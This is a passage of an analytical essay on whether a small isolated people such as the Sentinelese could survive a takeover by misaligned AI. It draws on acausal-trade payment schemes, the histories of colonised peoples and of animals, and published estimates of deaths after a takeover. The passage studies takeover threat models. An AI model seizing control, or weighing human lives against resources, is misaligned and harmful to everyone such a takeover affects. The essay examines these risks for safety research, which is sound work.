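The condition fails if successful civilisations are rare enough, and Soares suspects that they are. He and Matolcsi both assume the many-worlds account of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that a fifth of the branches succeed, because success or failure may already be certain in nearly all of them and he may not know which. If survival required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion would survive, and the people there would struggle to buy the rest of us a single star with everything they owned.

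Matolcsi answered that the payers could come from a civilisation that branched off from ours 200 years ago rather than today, as long as its people had once shared our worries. He and Greenblatt pointed out that if the outcome were fixed so firmly, a lifetime's work on AI safety could hardly change it, and Soares would do better to work on malaria. Soares replied that he would still try to influence a physically settled outcome if he did not know what it was. He agreed that 75 coincidences could probably save us if they started 50 years ago, when they could still change who was born. He was unsure whether they would be enough if they started today, and said he had not meant the figure as an estimate of our chances.

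This answer makes payment more plausible, but the payers would be less like us. People who branched off from us recently would care most about our fate, but almost none of them would survive. More distant relatives might include many more survivors, but they would also have many other doomed populations to save.

Greenblatt thinks an arrangement like insurance could overcome this. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their own AI, and all agree that any winners will pay to save the losers. Everyone then survives unless all three lose, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. Soares objected that competent civilisations would realise they were at low risk and would not join a pool with us, just as healthy people would not share a cancer policy with a smoker who had a huge tumour. Greenblatt answered that they would want to sign before they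 knew how much risk they faced. That makes sense for civilisations that start out equally uncertain, but it is less clear why one that had never been in much danger would join.

The trade might require very little generosity. In Greenblatt's cautious example, evolved species control 1% of reality and spend a millionth of their resources on saving others. Together they would offer a hundred-millionth of all resources, about fifty times what an AI would lose by waiting a year if no aliens were competing for territory.

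Soares also doubted that surviving humans would want to pay. He guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the survivors might prefer to keep their planets. Matolcsi replied that many people would obviously give up a few spare planets to save an Earth, and that they could do so without help from those who disagreed. He added that people who warned parents about their children's deaths, but would not spend a billionth of the future to prevent them, should admit that the children were not their main concern.

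A promise made now might do little to bind the people who would have to keep it. One commenter compared it to a child vowing to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well honour such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. But he feared that his future self might no longer feel the need to help once the danger had passed, so he wanted to commit himself in advance.

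The discussion changed both men's minds somewhat. Other commenters warned Matolcsi that binding promises to unknown agents could invite blackmail. He withdrew any firm commitment, but still intends to support the scheme if nobody finds a new reason against it and it would use only a small fraction of the resources. He also said he would now describe it mainly as insurance between young civilisations.

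Soares had argued that survivors could not tell which civilisations had really died, and would waste most of their payments on ones that had never existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that this was wrong while they were preparing a bet on the question. Simulators could, for example, watch for real species about to launch a dangerous AI. Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of such agreements was not vanishingly small. He still thinks the scheme amounts to selling us to aliens, since the aliens could skip the deception and buy us from the AI.

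### Other bidders and other failures

An AI that had taken over could also run simulations, and reward young AIs that ignored humans. Matolcsi expects humans to offer larger rewards, because they would give up several planets to save one Earth, and an AI that cared only about the number of planets would not make that trade. Other simulators might want something else. One commenter argued that if the proposal works, people should already be kinder to crows, in case crows' descendants rule some other world and are testing us in a simulation. Matolcsi replied that people now alive fear losing to AI, but no crow ever feared losing to primates and wished for such a deal.

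Another commenter suggested a simpler plan that would not require persuading any AI. Successful civilisations could simulate many possible worlds, find the humans who were about to die and bring them out to live in the real universe. But this would save only copies, and the Sentinelese in our world would still die.

Oliver Habryka, who also joined the discussion, thinks much of an AI's loss from sparing people would come from the risk of a rival. Matolcsi lists several ways the scheme could fail. The AI might not take simulations seriously, or might want something so cruel that decent people could not provide it. If it were racing to take over, it would not avoid mass killing for the sake of ten planets. He thinks it might attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that brought it closer to power, but would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason. Even a modest payment would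 therefore help protect a community that posed no threat, at least from deliberate attack.

### What the payment would buy for one island

Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed. If an AI killed all 200 Sentinelese and spared everyone else, it would lose one four-millionth of a planet, which is about 130 square kilometres of surface, or roughly twice the size of their island. Taking the island would then be worthwhile unless the AI thought there was at least a 32% chance that it was in a simulation. This threshold is higher than the 9% for the Earth as a whole because the island has fewer people for its area, and a payment per person gives less protection to sparsely populated places.

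Matolcsi would also pay two planets to an AI that killed most people but permanently left some human population alive and free. The Sentinelese could be that population, though the AI could choose any other group.

The scheme favours leaving people where they are more strongly than the other reasons do, because the payer also wants them to be free. Matolcsi asks for as little interference as possible, and offers up to ten more planets for improvements that he would approve of and the inhabitants would not really object to. He says he would judge these largely by what people in 2024 would have accepted. An AI trying to earn the full reward would then have to guess what people of our time wanted for the Sentinelese. Its evidence would include an Indian law that keeps outsiders five kilometres from their shore, and the views of a few anthropologists who would like to land.

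## What happened to isolated peoples and animals when stronger societies expanded

Optimists about superintelligent AI can point out that the Sentinelese still hunt and fish on their island, although the British Empire and then India could easily have taken it. Pessimists cite the peoples who disappeared, or the animals that lost their homes to humans who meant them no harm. An AI would differ from any of these expanding societies, but how much that matters depends on why the earlier cases turned out as they did.

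### Uncontacted peoples today

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups that avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. These groups live in ten countries, with 124 in Brazil and 28 in Peru. The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members, while some others have only a few survivors.

Survival International is a campaign group, so its count needs checking. An international working group has 188 records of isolated peoples in South America, according to Mongabay's *Indigenous delegates at the U.N. raise alarm on voluntary isolated peoples* (2025). Survival International gives the same figure, so the two counts may rest on much of the same evidence. Anthropologists have given lower numbers. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) puts the total for lowland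 South America at 50 or more. Part of the difference is probably that Survival International counts groups of the same people, such as the Yanomami, separately.

Its figures for what threatens these groups overlap, since many groups face several dangers at once.

| Threat | Groups affected |
|---|---|
| Logging | nearly 65% |
| Mining | more than 40% |
| Drug-trafficking gangs | more than 30% |
| Agribusiness | more than 20% |
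| Government infrastructure | at least 38 groups, or 19% |
| Missionaries | more than one in six |

Few of the people behind these threats, such as loggers seeking timber or missionaries seeking converts, intend to destroy an isolated group. Some do, and Domani's *Quanti sono i “popoli incontattati” e perché stanno scomparendo* reports that killing isolated groups is common where people extract resources illegally. But Survival International thinks mining and ranching are at least as likely as guns and violence to cause mass deaths.

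Disease has killed enormous numbers of people. About 75% of the indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon have died out since Europeans arrived, according to *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, and most of the surviving societies lost more than 80% of their people. But within a decade of peaceful contact, most surviving populations were growing by about 4% a year. At that rate, a society that had lost 80% of its people would recover its numbers in about 41 years. The same study puts the minimum viable population in the region at around 100 people, far below the usual rule of thumb of a few thousand.

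Contact does not have to be so deadly. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* reports that round-the-clock medical care and extra food can reduce deaths to near zero, a conclusion one of its researchers drew after reaching several groups within weeks of contact. In Paraguay in 1978, only one person in a band of 25 Ache died after contact. But deaths can rise if the care stops. Missionaries in Peru looked after the Yora well for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks.

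Survival International warns that nearly half of today's isolated groups could disappear within ten years if the activities threatening them continue. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but Walker and colleagues report signs in satellite images that isolated populations in Amazonia have been growing. Both could be right, since a group can grow while left alone and then collapse when outsiders arrive. In November 2026, Popular Science's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe reaches out for help in the Brazilian Amazon* described 20 Awá who sought out government officials, asked for yams and took them back into the forest. Survival International's director blamed loggers and ranchers invading their land.

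### How North Sentinel Island stayed closed

The Sentinelese had good reason to distrust visitors. In the nineteenth century, British colonists seized several of them, and the captives caught diseases and died, according to Infobae's *Los pueblos más aislados del mundo* (2026). From the 1960s to the 1990s, Indian officials kept trying to make contact. The islanders sometimes accepted coconuts, but in 1974 they shot a filmmaker in the thigh and speared the pig his party had left for them.

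India gave up these expeditions after 1996. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India told The Hindu that the Marine Police, the Coast Guard and the Navy now patrol the area to keep poachers out. Until about 2014 the policy was "hands-off". After a forest fire on the island and the disappearance of a Malaysian airliner, critics asked how anyone would know if the islanders were in trouble. A survey team flew over and saw 16 healthy people on the shore, and officials proposed adding "eyes-on" to the policy. By 2019 the government described this as its practice in a reply to parliament, which NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019) summarises.

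The legal basis is a 1956 regulation that bars outsiders from entering the reserves of the islands' tribes without a permit and prohibits transfers of tribal land, as the government explained to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house. Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. The American who left a can of drink on the beach landed on his third attempt and was spotted on the way back by a fisherman. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?*, he could have gone to prison for five years but paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $161.

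Survival International gives the islanders much of the credit, and thinks their resistance probably saved them from the collapse that other Andaman peoples suffered. Resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because the Great Andamanese fought too. They attacked the British penal settlement at Port Blair in 1859, a year after its founding, when they numbered perhaps 5,000. There were 625 of them in the 1901 census and 50 in the government's answer to the Lok Sabha. The British wanted the harbour and timber on Great Andaman. North Sentinel is surrounded by a reef and has no harbour, so driving visitors away was enough to make the island not worth the effort.

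### The Juma and the Inughuit

The Juma of the Brazilian Amazon were once numerous, according to testimony published by Survival International from Mandeí Juma, one of the last of them. Colonists brought them violence and disease, and then in 1964 hired gunmen killed at least 60 people and left only a handful alive. American missionaries reached the survivors in 1967. They cleared land for an airstrip and brought more disease, which killed one of Mandeí's sisters.

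In 1998, Brazil's indigenous agency moved the last six Juma more than 500 kilometres away instead of protecting their land. Two of them died there, and the other four returned in 2013. The last Juma man died of COVID-19 in 2021, leaving three daughters. They married men from another people, and some of their children still use the Juma name.

The gunmen meant to kill the Juma, but the missionaries and the officials did not. An AI that cared slightly about a remote people could easily repeat the officials' mistake and relocate them, since moving six people takes less effort than guarding a forest.

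The Inughuit of north-west Greenland did much better. Europeans first met them in 1818. There were perhaps 140 Inughuit by the 1850s, and there are roughly 700 to 800 today. Traders and explorers came, but outsiders did not want to farm or settle so far north.

The Inughuit's land, once worthless to outsiders, became valuable during the Cold War because the shortest air routes between the United States and the Soviet Union cross the Arctic. The Americans built a large air base at Thule in the early 1950s, and in 1953 Denmark moved about a hundred Inughuit more than 100 kilometres north so that the base could expand. The Inughuit survived as a people, and Danish courts later awarded them compensation but did not give the land back.

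### Chimpanzees

Animals may be a better comparison than other human societies, because the gap in ability is wider. *Can the AI be satisfied* points out that both species of chimpanzee (the common chimpanzee and the bonobo) are endangered even though many people work to protect them. Hardly anyone wants chimpanzees extinct, but enough people want land and wood more than they want chimpanzees, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest while keeping the land they already have.

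In *The Critically Endangered Western Chimpanzee Declines by 80%* (2017), Kühl and colleagues estimated that western chimpanzees lost four-fifths of their population between 1990 and 2014. During those years, people already admired chimpanzees, filmed them and passed laws to protect them. An AI that cared about remote human communities as much as people cared about chimpanzees might therefore save a few communities in reserves and lose most of the others.

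Even the people who study chimpanzees have harmed some of them. In *Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes*, Köndgen and colleagues (2008) examined tissue from chimpanzees that died in three outbreaks at a research site in Ivory Coast and found two common human respiratory viruses, which people had evidently brought into the forest. The team also found that the presence of researchers had strongly reduced poaching nearby. The researchers both protected and endangered these chimpanzees, much as missionaries did the Yora.

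In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected estimates of the share of species that die out within fifty years when a much more capable one appears, using cases such as the large animals that vanished after humans arrived. The estimates ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Their geometric mean, which gives less influence to the highest figures, was about 0.5%.

These rates are less reassuring than they seem because they measure the survival of whole species. Western chimpanzees could lose 80% of their number and still count as a surviving species. The rates are therefore some evidence about whether humans would survive somewhere, but very little about whether a particular group would. Freitas-Groff also warns that the causes of biological extinction may differ from anything an AI would do, and that intelligent animals, including humans, may be too unlike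 a superintelligence for the comparison to work.

### Horses

Horses show what can happen to a population that others keep for its work. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules in the country around 1915, and about three million in 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Owners sent many to slaughter, but much of the decline came from breeding far fewer replacements.

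American horses have since recovered to more than six million, most of them kept for riding, racing or company. The recovery favoured the horses people enjoy. In England, breeders registered only nine foals of the Suffolk Punch, a heavy farm horse, in 1966. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly keep many people but let the ways of life it found least appealing die out.

The Sentinelese have no jobs that machines could take, so their situation is closer to that of wild horses than working horses. Przewalski's horse, from the steppes of Central Asia, had disappeared from the wild by about 1970. The species survived because zoos had kept descendants of about a dozen captured animals, and since the 1990s conservationists have returned some of them to Mongolia. An AI could also keep a people alive in a shelter and later return their descendants home, but it would be hard to teach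 children raised there what their great-grandparents knew about living off a lagoon.

### What predicted survival

The most consistent difference between those that survived and those that did not is how much anybody wanted their land. The Sentinelese and the Shompen live in the same Indian territory, under the same 1956 regulation. India guards North Sentinel, but it plans a port and other works on the Shompen's island, Great Nicobar, which lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. The project would cost 810 billion rupees, roughly $9 billion. About 400 Shompen lived on the island at the 2001 census, most of them avoiding outsiders, and Survival International fears that the project could wipe them out.

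Powerful protectors also helped. Brazil was among the first countries to create reserves closed to extractive industry, according to UN News (2024), and 88 of its uncontacted groups live on land that the state recognises to some extent as indigenous. But protectors often give way when the land is valuable. For example, Heath (2026) reported in November that the Peruvian government had blocked a proposal to protect the territory of uncontacted Indigenous people. A study described by CTI (2026), a Brazilian indigenous-rights organisation, found oil and gas projects, logging concessions, mines and roads overlapping the territory of uncontacted groups in the forests along the Brazil-Peru border, which have the world's densest concentration of such groups.

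Isolated groups are not always safer when the stronger party knows they exist. Survival International says that companies mining nickel on the Indonesian island of Halmahera have known about the roughly 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa there for at least a dozen years, but have ignored or denied their existence. People who want land have an incentive to call it empty, though an AI that answered to nobody would not need to.

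Finally, some peoples survived because the stronger society could not reach them or live where they did. Malaria kept most Europeans out of the African interior for centuries. European states controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870, but with quinine, steamships and machine guns, they controlled about nine-tenths by 1914.

Generalising from the peoples who are still here is also risky. Today's uncontacted groups all live in forests, some of them on islands, because hiding or fighting could work there. Peoples on open plains and good harbours mostly met the expanding societies long ago. The Sentinelese show that survival is possible, but the 75% of Amazonian societies that died out are a better guide to how often it happens.

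### Which protections would hold against a superintelligence

Low land value would probably protect remote peoples for a while, since an AI would build near its existing factories first. But land is worthless to humans mainly because it is too cold, dry, steep or far from food, and machines don't need food. Ice caps and deserts could be among the better places for an AI to build, since they have few trees to clear and ice caps would also provide cooling. Disease and armed resistance would no longer keep outsiders away, because machines don't catch malaria and arrows would do them little damage.

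By shooting arrows, the islanders frightened people away and showed India that they wanted to be left alone. India eventually chose to respect that. Against an AI, the arrows would be useful only for showing what the islanders wanted, and only if the AI cared about that.

During the colonial period, rival empires, missionaries, courts and newspapers sometimes restrained one another. If a single AI took over and held all the power, nobody else could protect a remote community from it, so any restraint would have to come from the AI itself.

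The comparison with colonists overstates the risk from disease. Epidemics caused most of the deaths after contact in the Amazon, largely because the newcomers could not avoid carrying germs. Robots carry no germs of their own, and an AI could clean them before they landed. If it moved people somewhere safer, it could also provide the constant medical care that missionaries failed to keep up. An AI could therefore expand into a forest with far fewer deaths than in the Amazon, if it left the people enough land to live on.

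Comparing an AI to colonists understates the threat to habitat. Colonists breathed the same air as the people they displaced, ate similar food and needed the same range of temperatures, so however badly they behaved, they had no reason to make a place unfit for humans. An AI's factories could work in heat that would kill humans. In this respect, what happened to chimpanzees is a grimmer precedent than what happened to the Juma, but it is still too mild because humans and chimpanzees need the same climate.

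The role of sympathy is harder to judge. Nearly every protection in this record depended on members of the stronger society who came to care about the weaker one. Examples include the anthropologists who drafted a policy of non-intervention for India and the Guajajara volunteers who guard the Awá's forest, although the Guajajara are indigenous themselves. Such concern comes more easily to humans because they can imagine being driven from their homes. An AI trained on human writing might acquire some of it. The record suggests that weak sympathy across a society often fails to outweigh its desire for land. However, protecting the peoples who lost their land would have required their neighbours to give up a noticeable share of what they wanted, whereas an AI with the resources of space might give up less than a billionth.

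### Land rights in an economy run by AIs

AIs might also gain power without attacking anyone, by gradually doing more of the work and coming to own or manage most of the wealth. The islanders could still have legal rights on paper, but people disagree about whether those rights would protect them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), argues that people should worry less about giving machines human values and more about sharing a legal system with them. A society of many AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among its members. AIs that robbed humans would weaken the institutions that protected AIs from each other. Workers today could outvote or overpower retirees but do not seize their pensions, partly because they expect to need the same rules later. Hanson thinks humans could live similarly, as retired property owners in an economy they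 no longer understood.

Hanson's argument requires many AIs of comparable strength, because a single system with no rivals would have no one to keep the peace with. It also requires the AIs to see theft from humans as a threat to themselves, and colonial history has many cases where settlers did not see theft from native peoples that way. British settlers in Australia respected one another's deeds while treating the land as though nobody had owned it before they came, and the country's High Court did not reject that doctrine until 1992. A legal system can reliably protect everyone inside it without protecting outsiders. Hanson could answer that humans would start inside this one, since the AIs would be joining a system that humans built. That is a fair reply for people whose property the system already recognizes, but the Sentinelese hold no deeds and do not know the system exists.

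Peoples can lose their land without anyone abolishing their rights. In 1887, Native American tribes held about 138 million acres. Congress then began dividing reservations into private plots for tribal members and opening the surplus to settlers. Many of the members sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 the tribes held about 48 million acres, and much of the loss had happened through transactions that were legal at the time.

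*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AIs filled these roles, those institutions could keep running while human welfare mattered less and less to them, even if nobody planned this and no AI seized power. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies would have more reason to please those companies than its voters. Any country that held back from automating for its citizens' sake might fall behind its competitors. As people lost influence over the economy, they would also find it harder to protect their influence in politics.

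A state can protect people for decades without needing them, as India has done with the Sentinelese. They pay no taxes, serve in no army and buy nothing, yet India sends boats to guard their reef. It does so because other humans, whom it does need, want it to. If Indian voters, judges and officials lost their influence, the islanders would lose their protection, even though their own influence had not changed.

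The temptation to use isolated peoples' land would also grow as industry expanded. If solar panels turned a fifth of the 12 gigawatts of sunlight that falls on North Sentinel Island into electricity, it would sell for about $1 billion a year at five cents a kilowatt-hour. That would be about $10 million for each islander if a hundred people live there. Nobody offers India that much for the island today because there is plenty of cheaper land near existing power lines, but somebody might after industry doubles several more times.

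The Great Nicobar project is testing how well such rights hold when the land is valuable. On 5 October 2026 India's Supreme Court asked for faster scrutiny of the project and stressed the constitutional importance of protecting the tribes' culture, according to Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project* (2026). Later that month the government argued in the Calcutta High Court that Nicobarese tribal leaders were not necessary parties to the dispute over how it had settled the island's forest rights, as Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’* (2026) reports. The Nicobarese are in regular contact with outsiders and can at least send leaders to argue back, but the Shompen who avoid contact have to rely on others to argue for them, as the Sentinelese would.

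## Published probabilities and a calculation for one community

People who give a probability of "doom" from AI often don't say whether they mean that everyone dies or that AIs take control. In the poll *quick polls on agi doom*, which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum opened at the end of 2025, readers chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count a loss of control by itself. Readers also estimated how likely artificial general intelligence was to cause mass loss of life, and the median of 12 answers was 15%. We can't learn much from so few volunteers, and the 15% also covers futures in which no AI takes over. A survey of thousands of AI experts doesn't help either, because it did not separate losing control from dying.

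Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, did separate them, using historical comparisons such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Different ways of combining the comparisons gave an average chance of between 0.03% and 4% that such an AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The chance that it would control the resources humans now control was much higher, at 16–26%. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of control suggests that extinction would follow a loss of control between 0.1% and 25% of the time. That range is too wide to settle much, but it shows that someone could think a takeover fairly likely and extinction rare.

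### How Greenblatt reaches his figures

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction and, on average, about half of the people now alive would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached his estimates.

He counts uploads as dead if they would object on reflection, or if they are stored and nobody ever runs them. He also counts people as dead if the AI has changed them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. He would not call it extinction if people with full information freely chose to die out within his 300-year limit.

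Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. He also gives a 30% chance to a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. He doesn't explain the 15%, but it is also the chance that the AI has no motive to save anyone, in which case he would expect nearly everyone to die.

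He adds a 4% chance that an AI causes extinction because it actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of doing so. Treating the three dangers as independent gives

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Simply adding them gives 24%, and he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, some in the takeover and others because the AI's industry kills many people but not all. Average deaths are therefore

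0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

In the comments on his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If that replaces the 15% for expansion, the total rises to about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

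He also gave a probability for each of the two main sources of a small motive. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, assuming that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two sources were independent, the chance of at least one being present would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both. If every AI that cared also had enough incentive to trade, the chance would be only 75%. His estimates are also rough, since elsewhere in the same discussion he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50%.

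### Other estimates of deaths after a takeover

Christiano's figures are similar. In his reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people was nearer 50% than 99%. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that one would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. Those figures again imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people, or somewhat more if some did so later. Another commenter on the post first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20%.

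The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. Replying to Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance that the human species would survive past 2100 after losing power to AIs at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. His estimate covers a wider range of outcomes than Greenblatt's, including many in which people would be fairly content with losing power. He also recommended Greenblatt's notes as probably the best work on expected deaths, so the two estimates are not entirely independent.

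One critic of Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. The critic argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans heating up, so either they would defeat the AI or it would set out to exterminate them. The critic gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, 8% to an intermediate number of deaths, and 63% to fewer than 1% of people dying. One can recover the average by leaving out the 63% and assuming that half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases:

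(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89

This treats almost every future with few deaths as one without a takeover. Greenblatt's definition would include a takeover that killed no one, so the two averages may differ more than the underlying views do. Linch, another participant in the discussion of Hutchinson's post, also thinks a takeover that kills fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people is more plausible than one that kills 35%.

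Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly everyone to die. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that getting a highly capable AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, after it has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He doesn't claim to be highly confident that no humans would end up in an alien zoo or running on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he said every plausible future he could see for humanity after a failure to align AI involved something he would call death.

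| Source | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original notes | Extinction within 300 years of a takeover | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, original notes | Average share of people who die | about 50% |
| Christiano | Billions of deaths in a takeover | about 50% |
| MacAskill | No humans left after 2100, if AIs disempower humanity | under 50%, perhaps 20% or less |
| Greenblatt's critic | Average share of people who die | about 89% |
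| Soares | Everyone dies, if the AI is indifferent | nearly certain |

These writers disagree most about the chance that an AI would have a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts it at 85%. Christiano could imagine a chance as low as 50%, but not 10%, that an AI would care about humans at all, whether positively or negatively. A reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance of even a little care, including care arising from trade, at no more than 10–15%. Most of that probability came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AI picked up in training.

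Suppose everyone dies if the AI has no motive to save them. Lowering the chance that it has such a motive from Greenblatt's 85% to 12% then raises the chance of extinction from 22% to 89%. Keeping the 85% but tripling the probabilities of both other dangers in his calculation raises the chance of extinction only to 36%. Someone who accepted all of Greenblatt's other guesses could therefore reach a conclusion close to Soares's by changing only the chance that the AI has a motive to save people.

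### Why these figures don't settle the islanders' fate

If humanity goes extinct, the Sentinelese die too, so their risk cannot be lower than humanity's. On Greenblatt's figures, their risk is at least 25%. It could be much higher, because the islanders could die while people elsewhere survived. *quick polls on agi doom* lists futures in which an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever, or shelters them in a bunker until the Earth cools and they can repopulate it. If the AI chose a thousand people at random, the chance of including any of 200 Sentinelese would be about one in 40,000. MacAskill likewise explains why AIs would keep some humans, but those humans might not include any Sentinelese.

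Average deaths are even less informative about a remote community. Two hundred islanders make up one forty-millionth of humanity. If their risk of dying rose from 25% to 100%, Greenblatt's average would change by about two millionths of a percentage point. The average mostly describes people in cities and towns, who would be easier to infect and to bring to a shelter. It would be a better guide if takeovers killed either everyone or almost no one, because everybody's risk would then be about the same, but even a takeover that killed 95% of humanity could miss every remote community.

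Greenblatt also counts people as survivors if they are in shelters or were willingly uploaded, so even a survival estimate for the islanders alone would overstate their chance of being left intact.

### A calculation for one island

Consider a self-sufficient group of about 200 people on an island like North Sentinel. Three things must happen for the group to be left intact:

P(left intact) = *E* × *R* × *H*

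*E* is the chance that the group escapes the takeover with enough people to continue. *R* is the chance that, if the group escapes, it stays on the island because the AI neither kills its members nor takes them away for reasons unrelated to the climate. *H* is the chance that, if both of these hold, the AI preserves the land, sea, climate and sunlight the group depends on.

If the AI did not preserve the habitat, it might still rescue the islanders by sheltering them or by uploading them in a way they would accept. If *S* is the chance of that, then

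P(survives) = *E* × *R* × [*H* + (1 − *H*) × *S*]

This slightly understates survival because it leaves out people whom the AI takes away for other reasons but keeps alive.

Nobody has published probabilities for a group like this, so both sets of inputs below are illustrations. The first set stays close to Greenblatt's guesses. He expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average. Islanders would be out of reach of most attacks, though one infection could kill them all, so *E* is 90%. Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that an AI would actively want to do something deadly to many people. *R* is 90% to account for that and for a small chance that an AI relocates the islanders for their own good.

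His figures suggest about a 75% chance that people survive industrial expansion. Suppose the AI preserves the Earth in about half of those cases and builds shelters or uploads people in the rest. *H* is then about 40%, after rounding up. If the AI does not preserve the habitat, the same figures would make *S* a little under 60%. Lowering this to 55% allows for the chance that the AI fails to collect this particular group.

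The pessimistic set assumes a more destructive takeover and an AI more inclined to remove survivors. It gives a 12% chance that the AI has a small motive to keep people alive and an 80% chance that this motive is enough, which multiply to about 10%. Splitting that equally between preserving the Earth and rescuing people makes *H* and *S* about 5% each.

| | Close to Greenblatt | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
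| Group escapes the takeover (*E*) | 90% | 70% |
| AI does not kill or take away the group (*R*) | 90% | 70% |
| AI preserves the habitat (*H*) | 40% | 5% |
| AI rescues the group if the habitat fails (*S*) | 55% | 5% |
| **Group survives in some form** | **59%** | **5%** |
| **Group left intact** | **32%** | **2.5%** |

With inputs close to Greenblatt's, humanity has about a 75% chance of surviving somewhere, and this group has a 59% chance of surviving and a 32% chance of keeping its land and way of life.

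The habitat input, *H*, changes the result most. Starting from the first column, replacing either *E* or *R* with its pessimistic value lowers the chance of being left intact from 32% to 25%, while replacing *H* lowers it to 4%. Even if the group were certain to escape the takeover and the AI were certain not to remove it, its chance would rise only to 40%. The drop from *H* is larger partly because *H* has a wider range than the other inputs, but that range reflects the published disagreement over whether an AI would care at all.

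The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a caring AI preserves the Earth half the time, which no published estimate supports. If such an AI always preserved the Earth, *H* would be 75% and the group's chance of being left intact would be 61%. If it always used shelters or uploads, the group would have almost no chance unless the AI didn't want to expand quickly. Half may be too high for an AI that cares only just enough to save people, since preserving the Earth would take more of its resources than shelters or uploads.

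### How the links affect one another

Strictly, *R* should be the chance that the AI leaves the group alone in worlds where the group has already escaped the takeover, and *H* should assume that both earlier conditions hold. The inputs above don't meet these definitions because they come mostly from guesses about takeovers in general. Multiplying them also treats the conditions as independent, although an AI that cares about people would probably make several of them more likely to hold. It would try not to spread deadly diseases, would be less inclined to kill survivors, and would have a reason to preserve the climate.

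Suppose half of the possible takeovers involve a caring AI, and the averages stay at 90%, 90% and 40%.

| | Caring AI | Uncaring AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| *R* | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| *H* | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Left intact | 68% | 4% | 36% |

The group's chance of being left intact rises from 32% to 36%, because the good outcomes tend to occur together. The effect is proportionally larger with the pessimistic inputs. If one AI in ten cares, and the group's chances are 95%, 95% and 50% with that AI but 67%, 67% and zero with the others, the averages are still about 70%, 70% and 5%. The chance of being left intact nearly doubles, from 2.5% to 4.5%. That chance can't exceed the smallest of the three averages, however strong the correlation. The smallest average is 40% in the first set and 5% in the second.

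A good outcome at one link could also make a bad outcome at another more likely. A very powerful AI might take over with few deaths and then build so fast that the islanders lost their habitable climate sooner. A caring AI might be more likely than an uncaring one to take the islanders away, to protect them from disease and storms. If the two values of *R* in the table were swapped, so that a caring AI left the group on its island 85% of the time and an uncaring one 95%, the group's chance of being left intact would fall back to 32%.
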